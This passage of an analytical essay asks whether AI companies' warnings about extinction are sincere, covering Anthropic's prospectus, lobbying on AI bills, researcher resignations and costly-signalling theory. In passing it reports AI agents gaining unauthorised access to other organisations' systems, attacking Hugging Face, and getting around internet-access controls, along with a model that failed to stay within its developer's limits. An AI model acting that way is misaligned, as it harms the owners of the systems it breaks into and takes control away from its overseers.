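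Neither study shows whether companies intend to distract the public, since a company could try and fail. A better test of motive is which companies talk most about extinction. If they did it to hide present harms, the companies facing the most complaints about those harms should talk about extinction the most. Meta is an obvious candidate, since plaintiffs have accused it in court of designing addictive products. But Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

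### Legal protection

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who may buy its shares. In it, Anthropic warned that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This looks like a pure case of a warning against interest, because Anthropic addressed it to the people whose money it wanted.

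American law gives a company good reasons to warn investors about its own technology. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires a company to list the main risks to its investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's filing left out an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that listed the risk has a ready defence. Courts also tend to reject complaints about a hopeful forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. So when a lawyer is unsure whether a remote danger belongs on the list, it is usually safer to add a paragraph, at almost no cost, than to risk an omission that could cost the company billions of dollars.

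A warning of this kind has a very high false-alarm rate, because a careful company would include it even if the danger were slight. For example, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic says it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, which almost any company could say about almost any safeguard.

Some commentators were more impressed by the length of the list, though length probably has more to do with lawyers than with danger. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that they fill 93 of Anthropic's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. But Mills also gives a figure of 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers and which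 hardly anyone considers a threat to humanity.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes two professors. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, notes that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. David Hsu says that human extinction "is not an ordinary technology risk". These views are compatible, since listing risks is routine but very few companies have had reason to include that one.

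The filing also contains statements that are better evidence than the general warnings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had a legal reason to disclose this too, because courts have let investors sue companies that described something as a mere possibility after it had already happened. But inventing such an incident would also mislead investors, so the law encourages accuracy here as well as caution. Anthropic's statement that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident is also more informative than the usual language, because an insurer can dispute it.

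Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. For instance, Anthropic warns that an accident involving another company's AI could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that might hurt Anthropic's business. Presenting regulation as the danger fits badly with the theory that Anthropic wants strict rules to crush its rivals, although lawyers would probably have included the warning either way.

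A wish for legal protection can explain the wording of a prospectus, but not executives' speeches and essays from years earlier, when they had no shares to offer the public. If it were the main motive, the strongest warnings should also appear in the prospectus, but according to thezvi, Anthropic was milder there than it usually is elsewhere. OpenAI may eventually provide a comparison. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company filed its own papers confidentially in June 2026, and NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reported that it had not set a date for selling shares by early December.

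### Standing with recruits, donors and the public

Bristow and colleagues note that talk of existential risk helps companies hire, because it makes the work sound important. The best AI researchers can choose among several employers that all pay extremely well, and a researcher who fears the technology may prefer a company whose chief executive fears it too. A reputation for caution may also attract customers and officials. Anthropic evidently thinks Amodei's reputation is worth money, since Nolan found that the company lists damage to it as a risk factor.

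People outside the companies can also gain from giving warnings. A charity that works to prevent an AI catastrophe depends on donors who think one is possible, and if its staff concluded that the danger was small, they would have to find other work. Listeners tend to forget this interest when they treat such groups as disinterested. Journalists benefit too, because frightening stories attract readers. Bristow and colleagues add that people tend to see pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive.

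Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, has called the recent warnings marketing ahead of a share sale. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so he doesn't think AI is harmless. The dates give his charge some support. Amodei's essay appeared in September, the prospectus in October, and the shares began trading in November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the shares rose by more than 34% on the first day, and that Amodei promised Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He also said the sale, which raised $81.3 billion, had strengthened the company's finances and its resolve to do the right thing, a claim that suits the company.

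But a share sale in 2026 can't explain why Amodei held the same fears years earlier. At most, it explains why he voiced them so loudly in September, and the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation explain that at least as well. Marcus's charge is most plausible when applied to the pledges Amodei made on the day the shares began trading.

The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* compares AI companies with oil companies. Before the Paris climate talks in 2015, Shell, Saudi Aramco and other producers announced support for an effective climate agreement. Many of them also backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. They gained credit for supporting a policy that was unlikely to cost them anything, and later abandoned most of their climate plans. An AI executive who wanted only the credit would likewise ask for measures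 that governments were unlikely to adopt, such as a worldwide agreement to slow down.

The oil companies supported climate action partly for show, but the planet was still warming. Their support improved their reputation only because scientists had already persuaded many people that the problem was real. Similarly, warnings about AI can improve a company's reputation only with people who are already worried. Someone who finds the fears silly will think less of an executive who repeats them.

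### A motive is not a plan

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in October 2026 that the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all clearly false, partly because such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This is a convincing objection to the idea of a deliberate plot. A company that used warnings of extinction to sell office software would have to tell customers that its product might kill them and hope they noticed only how powerful it was. If it wanted rules that hurt its rivals, it would have to frighten politicians into acting and hope they didn't ban the product altogether. Its employees would also have to keep the plot secret, but AI researchers often change employers and speak openly about their previous ones.

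Alexander's post includes a story that supports his argument. In 2017 Page Hedley, then an adviser at OpenAI, suggested that AI companies form a coalition to avoid a dangerous race. He later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is one man's recollection, and it concerns cooperation between companies rather than public warnings, but it is some evidence that business-minded people at OpenAI did not see safety as a way to make money.

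Most of the better critics, however, don't allege a plot. Serazio says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the industry's leaders now believe their own myth. If a plan would have been foolish, that is a good reason to doubt that anyone adopted it, but it doesn't answer critics who think there was no plan.

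A motive can affect which warnings the public hears even if no speaker lies or schemes. Suppose 100 people set out to build AI companies and 50 of them fear the technology. If fear helps with recruiting, 20% of the fearful founders might succeed but only 10% of the others. The industry would then have ten fearful leaders and five calm ones. Two-thirds of its leaders would warn of disaster, although only half of the founders were worried, and the proportion would be the same if AI were perfectly safe.

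This kind of selection could explain some of the AI companies' warnings, but it also predicts that founders who aren't worried about AI will struggle. Meta and LeCun's company are reasons to doubt that the effect is strong. Selection also can't explain the fears of people who never sought money or staff for an AI company.

Critics weaken their case when they accuse a company of every motive at once. If the company asks for strict rules, they can say it wants to burden its rivals, and if it resists rules, they can say its warning was only meant to distract people. An accusation that fits whatever the company does isn't evidence of anything. Accusing a company of a particular motive is more useful if the critic first says what would show that the motive was absent.

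| Motive | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising power | The company stresses how capable its AI is and says little about disobedience | It volunteers evidence to customers that its AI is unreliable or less capable than they think |
| Burdening rivals | It asks for rules that it can afford and smaller competitors can't | It backs rules that exempt smaller competitors or limit its own best models first |
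| Diverting attention | It talks more about extinction when laws on present harms are close to passing | It supports strict laws on present harms at the same time |
| Legal protection | Its strongest warnings appear in documents that investors could sue over | It gives stronger warnings where they offer no legal protection |
| Standing | It warns audiences that admire warnings and asks for measures unlikely to pass | It gives the same warning to hostile audiences, or in private papers it never expected to become public |

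## Whether AI companies' lobbying matches their warnings

Lobbying is a good test of these explanations because companies take positions on particular bills. If a company warns in order to burden its rivals, it should back rules with high fixed costs that small competitors can't afford, and resist liability for harm its own products cause. If it believes its warnings, it should accept rules that fall hardest on itself. If it warns only for show, it should call for regulation in speeches and oppose it in meetings with officials.

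Companies that believe their own warnings may lobby the same way as companies that don't. A sincere company may oppose a badly drafted law, and an insincere one may endorse a law that only requires what it already does. The most informative evidence is how a company lobbied on rules that would have hurt its business, and what it wrote in documents it didn't expect the public to read.

### OpenAI from 2022 to 2025

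In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper about the AI Act, which Time magazine obtained and published the following June. Lawmakers were considering whether to classify general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, which would have required extensive testing and documentation. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 set fewer requirements for the makers of such models.

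On 16 May 2023, Altman told a United States Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable models. Eight days later he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back.

That makes OpenAI's warnings look insincere. OpenAI could answer that GPT-3 was not going to kill anyone, and that Altman wanted licences for much more powerful systems. But the high-risk category mostly covered present harms, such as unfair decisions on jobs and credit. The episode therefore fits Kayser-Bril's theory that companies talk about future catastrophe while resisting rules on the products they already sell.

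California's SB 1047 was a better test because it dealt with catastrophes. The bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers whose carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have been little use to a company hoping to hold back start-ups, because it spared them and made the leading companies liable.

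OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle such risks and that the bill would drive engineers out of California, although Congress was not close to passing anything similar. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, complained that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it when it was proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

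SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is much milder. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August 2025 the company wrote to Newsom suggesting that California count a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's voluntary code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so under its proposal it would have had almost nothing new to do.

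### OpenAI's change of position

In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for federal rules, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised it for describing *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law, in far more detail than the tests and thresholds the rest of the plan depended on. If Congress followed such a plan, it could override state laws immediately and leave the safety rules for later.

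After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). On 9 September Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, he wanted developers to promptly report in writing when a model gets around security controls, and to evaluate a model's alignment before release. OpenAI's models had just got around security controls, so these rules would have affected it as much as anyone.

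NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and to exempt open models. It would be odd for a company trying to burden its rivals to ask for this, because open models are among OpenAI's cheapest competitors.

Lehane's statement also backed four California bills. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent evaluation and auditing of AI systems. Newsom signed both on the day of the statement, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, or the day before, according to The Next Web. Public support that late can't have done much to get them passed. OpenAI said it had not previously endorsed some of the four bills but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. According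 to NDTV, OpenAI had lobbied against some of them.

A company that changed its mind after such an alarming summer might be sincere, or it might be responding to the polls. In Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Charlie Blaettler says that some industry leaders pay "lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". Blaettler works for Guardrails Alliance, a political group that exists to oppose Leading the Future, the best-funded committee on the industry's side.

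OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI says the gift was personal. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) contrasts the committee's campaign for federal preemption of state laws with OpenAI's praise for what it calls *reverse federalism*, in which states build up a national standard from below. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane counts Illinois's SB 315 as part of that effort. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI hopes the states will agree on moderate rules and Congress will then stop them from going further.

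But Leading the Future also spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary in June 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman later backed out of giving a further $25 million, after many OpenAI employees objected. Those employees evidently took the mismatch between the warnings and the lobbying seriously.

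In September Brockman signed the White House's voluntary safety accord for OpenAI, promising to work with independent auditors. Executives from Nvidia and Meta also signed it. If both people who fear a catastrophe and people who dismiss the idea will sign, a signature is not evidence of what the signer believes.

### Anthropic's public support and private draft

Anthropic has been more willing to support rules that bind it. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to weaken SB 1047, mainly by dropping a proposed state agency and the power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. But it was willing to keep liability for actual disasters, the provision that a company seeking regulatory capture would have fought hardest. After Wiener accepted many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

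Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but this is weaker evidence because, as the company said, the law mostly formalised what it and other leading developers were already doing.

Business Standard reports that Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, a committee that opposes preemption. That is a large sum in politics, but Anthropic takes in that much about every eight hours, based on the second-quarter 2026 revenue of more than $11.5 billion reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. The committee spent $15 million supporting Bores, who lost, and also backed Wiener, who won a seat in Congress.

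The best evidence of what Anthropic asks for in private is a draft bill that it showed to a few congressional offices and Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only to prevent an imminent, foreseeable disaster that would kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, although Anthropic was funding a committee that opposes preemption and Amodei had called it "too blunt".

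Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's version would let evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The blogger thezvi adds, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen well short of the draft's threshold for harm.

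Anthropic wrote binding duties for itself into a private draft, which a company that warned only for show would probably not have done unless it hoped to avoid stricter ones. But in several important respects Anthropic asked for less than a compromise bill already before Congress, when one might have expected someone as worried as Amodei sounds in public to ask for more.

Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, offers a more charitable explanation of Anthropic's draft bill. Quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and suggests that even a person who takes safety seriously might limit the government's shutdown powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Hashim says the Trump administration had already targeted Anthropic, so the company's fear of abuse could be both genuine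 and self-interested. The draft is also stronger than the FRONTIER Act in places. For example, it would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, which thezvi accepts is a big improvement.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics in a statement thezvi reproduces. He said the draft took its harm threshold from California law, preserved the states' ordinary liability law and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He also promised to revise the language on preemption. The principles Amodei published on 30 November were stricter, because outside testers would need a government licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the meantime. Anthropic may have been responding to its critics, to the election or to both.

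### Who has to obey

Rules can protect large companies from start-ups only if start-ups have to follow them. Most of the American proposals exempt small developers, measured by their revenue or by the number of arithmetic operations they use to train a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the FRONTIER Act's threshold as 10^26 operations.

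| Rule | Who must follow it | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | All makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the largest models | OpenAI lobbied against high-risk status |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave it qualified support |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Main duties only for developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI did not, but asked for additions in 2026 |
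| FRONTIER Act (before the House in 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Anthropic circulated an alternative with weaker enforcement |
| White House accord (2026) | Companies that sign, voluntarily | OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and two others signed |

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, and of causing a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a month earlier, but the bill's exemptions weaken his accusation because hardly any start-up reaches the $500 million revenue threshold.

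In October 2023, Yann LeCun similarly accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, and said their success would leave a few companies in control of AI. His complaint was partly about open models, which OpenAI asked Congress to exempt in 2026. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models' weights and would have suffered from limits on doing so. He and the start-up investor both had reasons to oppose regulation, just as the people they accused might have had reasons to want it.

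The exemptions don't rule out a broader version of the charge. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now big enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like. A company can benefit from that control without hurting any start-up, for instance by getting mild rules it can accept and then persuading Congress to forbid stricter ones. Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's blueprint are better evidence for this kind of capture than for a plan to shut out small competitors.

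Elon Musk's record fits another suspected motive, which is to use future dangers to divert attention from present harms. He supported SB 1047, which was about catastrophes, but his company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which was about discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). However, someone who simply thought the Colorado law was a bad one might have taken the same two positions.

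### What researchers have found about AI lobbying

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most worried that the industry would end up with weak rules or none at all, and they described few attempts to use strict rules against competitors.

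Only three interviewees discussed effects on competition. One said that AI companies were not trying to use regulation to keep competitors out, because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer applies. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is at least as true now. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new costs while forcing competitors to match their practices. This describes SB 53 quite well, although the competitors it forces to do so are also large companies.

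In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies influence policy by setting the agenda. For example, some companies tell officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or that safety and innovation are opposites. Others steer the discussion into technical details, where they know more than the officials. One interviewee complained that a focus on text and image generators lets companies avoid questions about policing, surveillance and war.

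Wei and colleagues also write that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. They base this on press reports, including the story about OpenAI's white paper, so their claim doesn't independently confirm that story. Trade associations make it easier for a company to take both positions, because an association can oppose a bill without naming any member. One congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

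*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common justifications, that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest, are arguments for leaving companies alone. If fear of extinction were the industry's main tool for capturing regulators, one would expect it to rank near the top. But the study counted what journalists chose to report, so it can't show how often lobbyists used each argument in private.

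### The interests of people who deny the danger

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about human extinction from AI. He reasoned that if such warnings were good for business, these executives should have been among the most eager to give them. Elon Musk was the only one of them who had said outright that AI threatens humanity's existence.

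Most of the others were dismissive or silent. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that can match people at most tasks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical and chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but didn't answer a question about extinction.

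Lovely's comparison is good evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole spreads fear for profit. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no established, profitable business to fund them and so may have needed excitement more. But Lovely also noticed that Altman had become more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In a 2024 essay about the coming age of AI, Altman mentioned only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs. It would be strange for him to leave out extinction at that point if talk of it was what attracted investors.

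Huang still rejects the warnings. When technology shares fell in September 2026 after Amodei's essay, he called the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nvidia's shares had just dropped 3%, and a slower industry would need fewer of its chips. Amodei also wants to restrict chip sales to China. Huang spent months lobbying for permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips there, and Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration granted it in December 2025. Nvidia spent $2.2 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's $2.1 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

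Listeners who discount Amodei's warning because he has shares to sell should treat Huang's reassurance the same way. Suppose, with made-up figures, that Huang would have a 95% chance of denying the danger if it didn't exist and a 90% chance if it did. Someone who began with a 10% estimate of the risk should lower it only to about 9.5% after hearing him. Because he would probably deny the danger whether or not it existed, his reassurance is only weak evidence against it, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real either.

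Zuckerberg's motives are easier to see because there is an account of what he said in private. In his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a dinner in 2014 at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Metz says Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. He may also have thought Musk was wrong, but he clearly saw the warnings as bad for business. Meta put $65 million into its AI campaign for the 2026 elections and later took back $25 million, according to a news report that thezvi quotes.

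Microsoft has moved furthest from the position Lovely recorded. After Amodei's essay, its executives joined the call for some kind of pause, and the company published a code of conduct promising that its models would never resist shutdown. By Calvert's reasoning, a new warning from a company that used to dismiss the danger is more informative than Huang's continued dismissal. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose chief executive, Altman, had already endorsed the slowdown.

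## What warnings cost those who give them

A company can call for a pause while continuing its own work, so listeners who doubt its sincerity often look for a costly signal, which is a sacrifice that someone who didn't believe the warning would probably refuse to make.

### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an observer can learn something from a costly act. An employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see how much education they have. In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much.

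Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant could raise his pay by 1, but the education would cost him 1.5, so he doesn't get it. The same education would cost a more productive applicant only 0.75, so she gets it. The employer can now tell them apart, although studying has made nobody more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work. Everyone would meet a requirement below 1, and nobody would meet one above 2.

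A high cost is therefore not enough to show that a warning is sincere. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less productive applicants more. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Likewise, a costly warning separates sincere speakers from insincere ones only if it would cost the insincere more than they would gain from being believed, while the sincere still find it worth giving.

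Resignations can meet this condition even though two researchers with the same contract lose the same pay by leaving, because Spence counted psychic costs as well as money. A researcher who thinks she is helping to build something that could kill her children finds it painful to stay, while a colleague who thinks the danger is nonsense doesn't. She loses less overall by leaving than the colleague would, so her resignation can be informative.

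Spence had job seekers in mind, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. For more prominent people, he noted, reputation can take the place of signalling costs. If the public caught an AI executive faking his fears, he would suffer for it for years, but it is very hard to catch someone faking a belief about the future.

### Four kinds of cost

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper distinguished four kinds of cost that can make a signal credible.

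| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if the sender breaks a promise | A public commitment to test new models |
| Sunk cost | At the start, with no refund | Building a large facility for testing AI |
| Instalment cost | In the future, over and over | Accounting for how data centres use their AI chips |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but the sender may earn some of it back | Investing in models whose workings people can understand |

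The centre's best-known example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar one. The centre classed the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an instalment cost. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman complained to her about its unfavourable comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic.

A small cost may not make a warning more credible. In experiments on how people judge costly signals, a low-cost signal was no more credible than one that cost nothing, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. This pattern did not hold for reducible costs.

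### Three resignations

Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up the least. He left Google in May 2023 at 75, telling the BBC that it was time to retire. Google had bought his start-up for $44 million ten years earlier. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that researchers who left Google over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested (they had stayed long enough to own them). That is very likely true of Hinton too. Leaving also gave him the freedom to speak and a much larger audience.

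Hinton's departure from Google is weak evidence that he feared AI, because at 75 he might have retired then anyway. His warning is still credible, because he had little to gain by inventing it. He already had money and a Turing Award, and he wasn't retaliating against Google, since he said it had acted very responsibly.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. He refused, risking shares worth about $1.7 million according to press reports and roughly 85% of his family's wealth by his own estimate. After journalists revealed the policy, Altman apologised and OpenAI let former employees keep their shares.

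Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end, but what his choice signals depends on what he expected when he made it. Someone who cared mainly about money would have signed, because signing required only silence. Kokotajlo now heads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that city lawmakers called Kokotajlo to testify. He could hardly have counted on such influence in April 2024.

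Jacob Coxon's case is more mixed. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months, and he told Mills that employees' shares start to vest after six. If he had waited until November, he would have owned his first shares at about the time the company listed. The listing made thousands of employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and had the money as well. A later warning might have drawn less attention, since the attack on Hugging Face was still recent in September, but that seems a small risk compared with the shares.

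"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Mills. That is true, but he still owned shares from his three years at OpenAI. In November he called them "blood money" but kept them, explaining "I like money, bro", according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). After people ridiculed him, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, without saying which. His resignation may have made those shares more valuable if warnings make AI companies look powerful and raise their valuations, but if warnings frighten investors, he lost money on both companies.

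Coxon also gained from his warning. His post had more than 115 million views within two days. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", but after the post the speaker of the New York City Council asked for him by name as a witness. He now plans to work for a non-profit, perhaps in AI safety. But Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* says that before leaving he took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety job at Anthropic. If that account, which comes from him, is right, he doesn't seem to have been planning a stunt.

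Kokotajlo's refusal is the best signal of the three because he stood to lose most of what his family owned. Coxon gave up shares he hadn't yet earned but kept a stake that may be worth a lot of money. Both acts are still good evidence that the warnings were sincere, though not that they were accurate.

The Straits Times also reports a proposal to pay whistleblowers a share of any fines. This would probably bring more honest warnings, since fewer people would have to risk their livelihood to speak. But it would also attract people who wanted the money, so listeners would learn less from each warning.

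### Pauses and promises

Companies' sacrifices are harder to interpret, because a company often has several reasons for a decision. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent got around controls on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause training and other work with its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

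These decisions are evidence that OpenAI believes its models are hard to control, but much weaker evidence that it believes AI could kill everyone. Even a company that dismissed the risk of extinction would hesitate to release a model that might attack strangers' computers, because the victims could sue.

The pauses don't seem to have cost OpenAI much revenue so far. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that a company can keep selling its existing models while it stops developing new ones. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50%, to $10 billion, in the third quarter, which included the August pause. OpenAI would lose more later if a rival used the time to build a better model.

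Anthropic's main sacrifice was its promise to admit outside evaluators. This is partly an ongoing sacrifice, since Anthropic has to put up with the evaluators for as long as they stay. By Spence's reasoning, the promise is a good signal that the company has little to hide, because close observers will find more to report at a careless company than at a careful one. But admitting evaluators doesn't slow Anthropic down, so the promise is little evidence of how much the company would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

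Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a promise that could have cost it far more. Its safety policy had committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

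Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why promises of this kind tend to fail. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise works only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise such a government can make the promise, wait until it is powerful enough, and then break it. Intentions and leaders can also change.

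Both problems affect a company's promise to pause. The promise matters most when the company's models are most powerful, which is also when the company would lose most by pausing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to Gulf News, so it had much more to lose by falling behind. That growth also suggests that customers didn't punish it for changing the policy, so listeners should discount its new promises. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly instead of leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to honour.

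### The fall of 14 September

On Monday 14 September 2026, after Amodei's weekend call for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%.

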